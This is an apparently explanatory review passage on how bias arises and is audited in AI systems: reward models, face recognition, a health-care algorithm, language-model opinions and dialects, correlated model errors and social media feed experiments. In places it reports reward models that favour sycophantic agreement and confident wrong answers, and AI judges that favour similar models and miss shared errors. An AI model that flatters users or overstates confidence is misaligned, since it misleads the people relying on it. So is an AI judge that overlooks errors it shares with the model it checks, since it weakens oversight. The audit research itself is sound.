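Other biases persisted. All five models favoured a confident wrong answer over the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them, sometimes so much that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. The scores also depended on where an answer appeared in a list and, weakly, on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models.

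Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and position by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to each bias and removing it. Average accuracy on a general test stayed between 69% and 70%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Papadatos and Freedman's penalty, which used a similar signal, reduced sycophancy in comments on poems. But that test had no right answers, so it could not have shown whether justified agreement fell too.

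These audits do not show that human raters caused the biases, because a reward model's scores also depend on data selection and the language model it was built from. Fein's team did not test whether language models trained on these rewards would adopt the same biases.

### Raters' working conditions

The same rater may also judge differently when stressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but have not yet shown, that raters in stressful working conditions will favour replies that validate feelings early and strongly, and that models trained on their choices will write more such replies.

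Suppose raters choose the more validating of two replies 50% of the time when rested and 70% when distressed. If they record 30% of their labels while distressed, the more validating reply wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56% of comparisons on average, regardless of the dataset's size.

The authors suggest two ways psychological strain could affect workers who compare chatbot replies. The workers might also label harmful content and carry the strain from one task to the other, or the conversations they compare might themselves be distressing. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is much less about people who compare replies.

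The proposed audit can start with public language models, but a very validating reply could also come from an AI judge's rubric or deliberate training for warmth. To isolate the effect of raters' working conditions, researchers would need to know who made each choice, when, and after what other work. Preference datasets sometimes record the time and the rater but usually omit the rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks. An employer could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning raters to different workloads and giving them the same pairs of replies.

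## Audits of deployed classifiers and language models

People encounter bias in finished systems, not in datasets or reward models. Auditors can often measure precisely how a system's error rates differ between groups, but without the training data they need other evidence to tell whether a skewed sample, wrong labels or something else caused the difference.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. No program misjudged more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% with Microsoft's program, 34.5% with Face++ (a Chinese service) and 34.7% with IBM's.

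*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had updated their programs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, 4.1% and 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, although the companies may have differed in other ways.

Dataset skew was a plausible cause. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard face dataset and 86% of another, so a developer who relied on such datasets could easily overlook the problem. But the auditors did not see the companies' training data or know what the companies had changed, so they could not show that better data caused the improvement.

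### False matches in face recognition

Recognising a face is a different task from guessing a person's sex. A face recognition program scores how similar two photographs are, and treats them as showing the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. Some systems compare one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, while others search a database, called a gallery, for a match. A false positive matches two different people, and a false negative misses a true match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

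In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positives, in which photographs of two different people are judged to match, were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. When the algorithms searched a database of police photographs, some had smaller gaps between groups, and those with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate.

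Some algorithms still have very large gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia or South Asia. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

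Differences in group size within the gallery explain part of these differences. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances of producing a false match. NIST makes a rough correction by dividing each group's rate by its number of people in the gallery, since most false matches in this test are between people of the same sex and region. This reduces the ratio of 200 to about 60. In another NIST example, West African women had 19 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women. Only 10,675 West African women were in the gallery, so the same correction raises that ratio to about 50. The correction does not work for algorithms that search the gallery without comparing every photograph.

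Error rates also vary with age. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that an algorithm from March 2023, using a fixed threshold, wrongly matched photographs of about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, a more than 200-fold difference.

NIST reports that some developers have dealt with these gaps since 2019, but that leading algorithms generally still spread their errors unevenly. The gaps are much smaller for false negatives than for false positives. NIST advises buyers to study the results for the particular algorithm they plan to use, because an average would hide both the best and the worst.

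### How far skewed data explain the gaps

NIST attributes the uneven false positive rates to developers who neither use diverse training data nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates. Its test cannot prove this because NIST treats each algorithm as a black box and doesn't retrain it on different faces.

The best evidence that dataset skew explains the gap comes from comparing developers. In the 2019 tests, some algorithms from Asian countries did not have the large gap between Asian and white faces common in American ones. Grother likewise reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates for Chinese faces. This pattern fits dataset skew because developers in China probably have more Chinese faces to train on, but they may also choose different designs or training goals. A planted-bias experiment could separate these explanations by training the same network on different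 mixtures of faces.

False negatives often come from poor photography instead. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. In these cases, a better camera set-up may help more than new training data. Poor photography cannot fully explain false positives, because large gaps between groups appear even in high-quality portraits.

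### Police searches in the UK

British police use face recognition to compare pictures from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The system dates from 2013 and was upgraded in 2021, but the government did not commission an independent test until the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory carried out the test, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025.

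If the right person was in the test gallery, the algorithm, made by the company Cognitec, found them in over 99% of searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports how often searches for people who were not in the gallery returned somebody else:

| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
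| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false match rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men, and the rate for Black men is ten times the rate for white people. These figures come from a test gallery, so they do not show how many real police searches produced a false match.

Skewed training data may explain why the facial recognition algorithm scores some groups' faces as too similar, but the threshold police chose for a match also helped determine how many false matches followed. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a version they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate one gave them fewer potential suspects. NIST recommends setting the threshold according to the group with the most false positives, which means accepting more missed matches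 in every group.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and it planned to trial it in police work in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory has also tested an algorithm from the company IDEMIA for a new national face-matching service. The Home Office chose that algorithm through a competition that considered performance in the department's own tests.

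The Home Office also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that the police treat matches as intelligence rather than evidence. These checks reduce the risk but may not remove it. Grother warns that people struggle to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when they are tired, rushed or looking at faces from a group they do not know well. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches as of March 2026. We can't calculate an error rate from that count, because nobody knows how many cases went undocumented.

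The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the facial recognition bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Health spending as a measure of need

A clear example of a biased label comes from American health care. Many hospitals and insurers use an algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial product, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

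The algorithm used insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to give each patient a risk score. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those in roughly the top half. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care, so cost was a proxy label for health need.

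At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar control, so the finding did not rest only on diagnosis counts.

But the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including worse access to care and less trust in doctors. Because the health system spent less on sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of spending underestimated their need. More records of the same kind could not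 have corrected this one-sided label error.

The researchers used two methods to measure how much this affected selection, which are often confused in summaries of the study. They first used the existing scores to simulate replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label.

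| How patients reach the top 3% | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|
| Commercial algorithm | 17.7% |
| Simulated swaps until equally sick at the cutoff | 46.5% |
| New model trained to predict total costs | 14.1% |
| New model trained to predict active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Changing the label from costs to illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation of equal treatment at the cutoff, not from a model trained on a better label. The simulation could use patients' actual illnesses, whereas a model has to predict them from insurance records.

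Obermeyer's team then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. When the two groups replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The new label counts a chronic illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so a model trained on it will still underestimate the needs of patients whom doctors rarely see. The study measured who would be selected, but not whether the additional patients became healthier.

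### Why this audit could find the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and separate measurements of patients' health, a combination auditors seldom see. Black patients made up about 12% of all patients but 17.7% of those selected. The medical records showed that this was not favourable treatment, because Black patients had greater needs. With only the scores and patients' race, the researchers could have mistaken it for favourable treatment.

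The researchers also used the data to test other explanations. If the algorithm had had too few Black patients to learn from, it should have predicted their costs less accurately than those of white patients, but it did not. The researchers then tested the label's effect experimentally by training new models with different labels on the same patients and inputs.

Auditors of face recognition systems can usually check the output against correct answers, since the photographs come with identities, but they cannot change the training data. Auditors of hiring or policing systems may not even have correct answers, because nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have worked or who committed unrecorded crimes.

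### Opinions in language models

Many questions put to a language model have no correct answer, so auditors compare its answers with those of different groups of people or ask people to judge them. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant and Google's the weakest. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

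This audit measures how slanted readers find the answers. A true statement may seem slanted if one party disputes it, so perceived slant does not show that an answer is wrong. It also does not show where the slant came from.

Training on human feedback may shift the opinions a language model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models not trained on human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while those trained on it were closer to liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. All the models represented some groups poorly, such as people over 65 and widowed people.

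The contrast suggests that the later stages of training moved the models' opinions. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the raters' own views, the company's instructions to them, or the examples it chose for training. To test the raters' influence directly, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the choices of different groups of raters and keep everything else the same.

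### Cultures and languages

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with surveys of people's values around the world. All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer like a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results for 71–81% of countries. It did not help for the rest, so users cannot rely on it.

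*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which produced the Community Alignment dataset, also surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A model can therefore be close to a country's average while leaving out most of the disagreement within it.

Survey-style audits may also measure the effect of the test's wording rather than a stable property of the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that changing how they presented questions could greatly change a model's apparent cultural values. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and instructing a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A result that holds across many wordings and also appears in ordinary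 conversations is much stronger evidence than a result from one questionnaire.

### Dialects

Audits can isolate the effect of dialect by giving a model the same message in two dialects, so that any consistent difference in its responses must come from the wording. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used this method in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) to compare African American English with Standard American English in models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models' verdict was guilty in 68.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 62.1% for speakers of Standard American English.

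The models rarely expressed such stereotypes when the researchers asked about Black people directly. Training on human feedback had reduced openly negative statements but not the bias triggered by dialect. A company that tests a model only by asking about named groups could therefore miss this bias.

The pattern also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Unlike in the American study, explicitly calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than writing in dialect did. This may be because training against explicit stereotypes focused on race and neglected German regional speech, but the audit did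 not test this.

These designs show that dialect affects a model's decisions, but they do not show whether the association came from the original training text, the raters or both. The decisions were also hypothetical. All these audits of opinion, culture and dialect tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026, so their exact figures may not hold for current products.

### Models that are less biased than people

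An unequal result from a model does not mean that people would have done better. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on applications to an Asian company that made small loans, typically about $450. The data covered 311,200 applications from January 2015 to September 2017. Employees decided all of them without help from a model and approved about 44%.

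The employees favoured women in two ways. They expected men to be worse borrowers than otherwise similar women, and they were stricter with men even when they expected the same profit. The employees learned from returning customers' repayment records, so their mistaken expectations faded, but their preference for women remained. Hu and colleagues separated the two biases with a mathematical model of how employees made decisions, so the split depends on that model's assumptions.

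This company had approved every applicant for one month, which is unusual for a lender, so the researchers had repayment records for people the employees would have turned down. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the employees approved a larger share of the women who would repay than of the men who would, with a gap of 9.69 percentage points. Removing the employees' preference for women in a simulation reduced the gap to 6.94 points.

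Hu and colleagues then trained models to predict which borrowers would default, using data shaped by the employees' past decisions. The models inherited some of the employees' bias but generally showed less of it than the employees did, even without any fairness requirement. Removing the human biases from the training data made the models fairer still, and this benefit was much larger for new applicants than for returning ones.

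The models probably did better partly because they learned from repayment, not from the employees' opinions of applicants. The employees' bias affected which borrowers appeared in the records, but not who repaid. A model trained to imitate their approvals would have had a biased label and might have copied much more of the preference. The study does not conflict with the health-care audit. Models can improve on human decisions when their label is close to what matters, but spending, the label in that audit, was a poor measure of need.

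The study covers one company and a bias in favour of women, so the size of the improvement may not apply elsewhere. The models were built for research, and the company had not deployed them. Hu and colleagues suggest using models for returning applicants and people with reduced bias for new applicants.

### Many decisions from one system

A biased model can affect more people than a biased loan officer because it can be applied to every applicant. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health algorithms like the one they studied are applied to about 200 million Americans each year. At that scale, even a small error rate can affect many people.

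In face recognition, the size of the database multiplies the error as well. If an algorithm wrongly matches two people with probability $f$, and compares a person with $N$ others, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N\approx Nf$$

when $Nf$ is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms. If the rate were 100 times as high for one group, and all the cheats in the database belonged to that group, about 49 of every 1,000 innocent visitors from the group would set off an alarm, compared with one in every 2,000 at the lower rate. Searching for members of a group more often adds further false matches, even if the algorithm stays the same.

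Central systems are also easier to correct. Replacing the algorithm in the British police database changes searches for every force at once, whereas thousands of officers would each have to unlearn their own biases. But this only helps if somebody tests the system and acts on the result.

### Shared errors across systems

Competition between suppliers gives people a second chance only if the suppliers' systems make different mistakes. Suppose three employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. All three would reject 0.8% of qualified applicants if the programs' errors are independent, but 20% if the errors are identical. Each program's accuracy is the same in both cases, so auditing the programs one at a time would not detect the difference.

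*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether commercial systems for text, images and speech fail on the same cases. Across 11 datasets, there were some cases that every available system misjudged. When one system improved, it was mainly on cases that another system already handled correctly. In skin-disease images, these shared failures showed racial differences that did not appear in human diagnoses.

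Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

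*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. An AI judge may therefore miss errors it shares with the model it is checking, and adding a judge from another company may help less than expected.

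The similarity extends to tasks with no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time. Most answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Someone who consults several models to get a wider range of ideas may get much the same ideas from each.

Measurements show that different products often fail on the same questions. Shared training data are an obvious explanation, since many developers collect text from the same parts of the web. Developers may also train on other models' outputs or reward similar styles. Some agreement on wrong answers may come from the test rather than the models, because a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in its answer key. Separating these causes would require models trained on deliberately different data.

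## Field experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed has no correct order for an auditor to check it against. Researchers can instead ask users whether they want the posts a platform picked for them, or randomly give some users a different feed.

### What Twitter picked and what users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, took the first approach with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political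 tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

The chronological list reflects which accounts people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both lists, so any extra anger in the engagement list comes from the ranking. The table shows how the engagement list differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

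| Users' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers also felt slightly happier (+0.12), so the ranking favoured tweets that stirred people up in general, not only unpleasant ones.

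Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But users wanted the tweets in the engagement ranking only slightly more overall, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' theory of impulsive use predicts this kind of gap between how much time people spend on a platform and what they want to see there.

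The study compared two lists of tweets at one moment and did not change anyone's feed. Participants also rated tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern in the tweets' emotions and hostility, so those findings do not depend only on the participants' judgment.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched, and −1 that they were opposite. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts that X promoted from among them were slightly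 opposed to those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Replies may explain part of the gap between the posts from followed accounts and the ones X promoted.

Likes and reposts matched people's values, but Democrats' replies conflicted slightly with theirs (−0.07). People sometimes reply to object, and X's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes, so objecting to a post could bring the user more posts of the same kind. However, Epstein and colleagues observed users rather than running an experiment, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data on individual reactions are also thin, covering 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies.

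### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third list. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this list were happier than those in the engagement list, and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan.

The list ranked by readers' stated wishes was less partisan than the engagement list, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement list. Following people's stated wishes could make a feed more pleasant for them while narrowing the range of opinion they see.

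An earlier study of Facebook found the reverse for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly by deliberate choice, and not only by a reflex they correct when asked.

When the researchers ranked tweets by users' answers and broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the list contained far less hostility and did not shift toward the reader's own side. This list and the one without the tie-break were both exploratory, and both drew on a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, including civil posts by opponents that may have been rare in this one. But it would have to predict users' answers, which the researchers already had.

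### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, looked for signs that feed ranking makes people more hostile to their political opponents over time, and did not find them. One might expect such an effect if a ranking makes people think worse of their opponents after each tweet.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, so a chronological feed does not simply fix the faults of engagement ranking. Over three months, the change had no detectable effect on users'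 political attitudes or on their dislike of the other party (affective polarization).

A second experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes how researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight measures of attitude changed measurably, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Reducing the number of reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

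### Moving partisan hostility up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the placement of one kind of content, without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension reordered the feed before the participant saw it.

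The study followed 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The feeds stayed as they were for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment with 727 people pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, and another with 529 people inserted extra hostile posts. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports how warmly participants felt toward the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100:

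| Change to the feed | Hostile posts moved per user per day | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | 85.4 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | 10.9 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, by 5 and 4 points out of 100 respectively, and people who saw extra hostile posts reported more of both. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

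Both intervals almost reach zero, so the effect on warmth could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Adding 11 hostile posts a day had about the same effect as pushing down 85. Perhaps each added post has more effect than each one pushed down, or perhaps the estimates are too rough to compare.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but not that engagement ranking promotes them. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. On this evidence, the ranking would spread hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. That may be only part of the explanation, because Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking also selected angrier political tweets.

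### Switching X's algorithm on or off

In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept their usual feed, so the study tested the effects of switching in both directions.

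| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on came to resemble those who had been using it all along, while switching it off had almost no effect. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

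Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

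A chronological feed thus still reflects earlier recommendations, including the feed that Milli and colleagues used as their baseline. If the engagement ranking had already influenced whom their participants followed, comparing the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds understates the ranking's total effect.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but they may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. The experiment that switched the algorithm on had only 1,206 participants, and its effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on a platform owner's preferences, so ranking by engagement may not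 be the only reason for the conservative shift.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A recommender that keeps learning can also defeat the purpose of a change to its feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Over about a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which 28 celebrities asked viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the recommender added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user's bonus ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

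The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. If the whole difference in late-night use came from the extra 16% of users who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. After eight weeks, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

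Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. A recommender may underestimate a user's interest in celebrity videos. It then rarely shows them, so it collects too few reactions to correct the estimate. The bonus put a celebrity in front of such a user. When the user watched, the reaction entered the training data, and the next update changed the feed. The recommender received the reaction as a sign of interest in celebrities, even though the celebrity's message was to stop watching.

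Changes in the feeds fit this account. After the campaign, users who had been eligible for the bonus were shown a larger share of videos about games, anime and sports, and a smaller share about books, cars and news. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not cover, did not change, so the reminders probably had not made people like the app more overall.

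The randomisation gives strong evidence that the bonus increased use, but weaker evidence of why. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos grew by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

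Cause and effect could also run the other way. If the reminders kept people up for some other reason, those people might have watched more games at night, and the recommender would have adapted to that. The app assigned the bonus at random, but it did not randomise whether the recommender kept learning. It could have separated the two explanations by no longer updating the recommender for a random half of the users eligible for the bonus.

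### Why the results differ

Effects were not larger in longer experiments. Warmth toward the other party changed within a week on X, but attitudes on Facebook and Instagram had not changed after three months. The choice and timing of measurements seem to matter more than an experiment's length. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings after each tweet, and Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger that were gone by the final survey. In the study of X's algorithm, opinions on current events changed but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks.

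The studies also differed in how much politics the feeds contained. News and political information made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw. In the reranking study on X, politics and social issues made up 32% of the posts, partly because the researchers had screened out people who saw little political content. Reranking a feed is less likely to change political attitudes if few of the posts are political.

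Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it did not change their attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. Only the experiment on X also switched an algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it, and their opinions did change. This difference in design explains most of the apparent conflict between the results from Meta's platforms and those from X.

None of these designs can detect what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everybody. Suppose a campaign writes angry posts because they spread well, and an experiment moves 5,000 of the campaign's 50 million readers to a chronological feed. The campaign loses at most 0.01% of its audience and has no reason to write differently. If the whole platform switched, the campaign might write calmer posts, or post more often to stay near the top. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiments leave out such effects,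 and so does their own study.

A related problem is that the video app trains its recommender on everyone's behaviour, so the reactions of users who saw the reminder may have altered the comparison group's feeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the measured effect too small. Randomising whole communities that have little contact with one another, instead of individuals, would reduce both problems but would require the platform's cooperation.

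### Other signals to rank by

Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use surveys in their rankings. The companies ask some users questions such as how interested they are in a post, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the predictions to each post's ranking score. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back, though this is the judgment of people who know the internal tests rather than the result of a published experiment.

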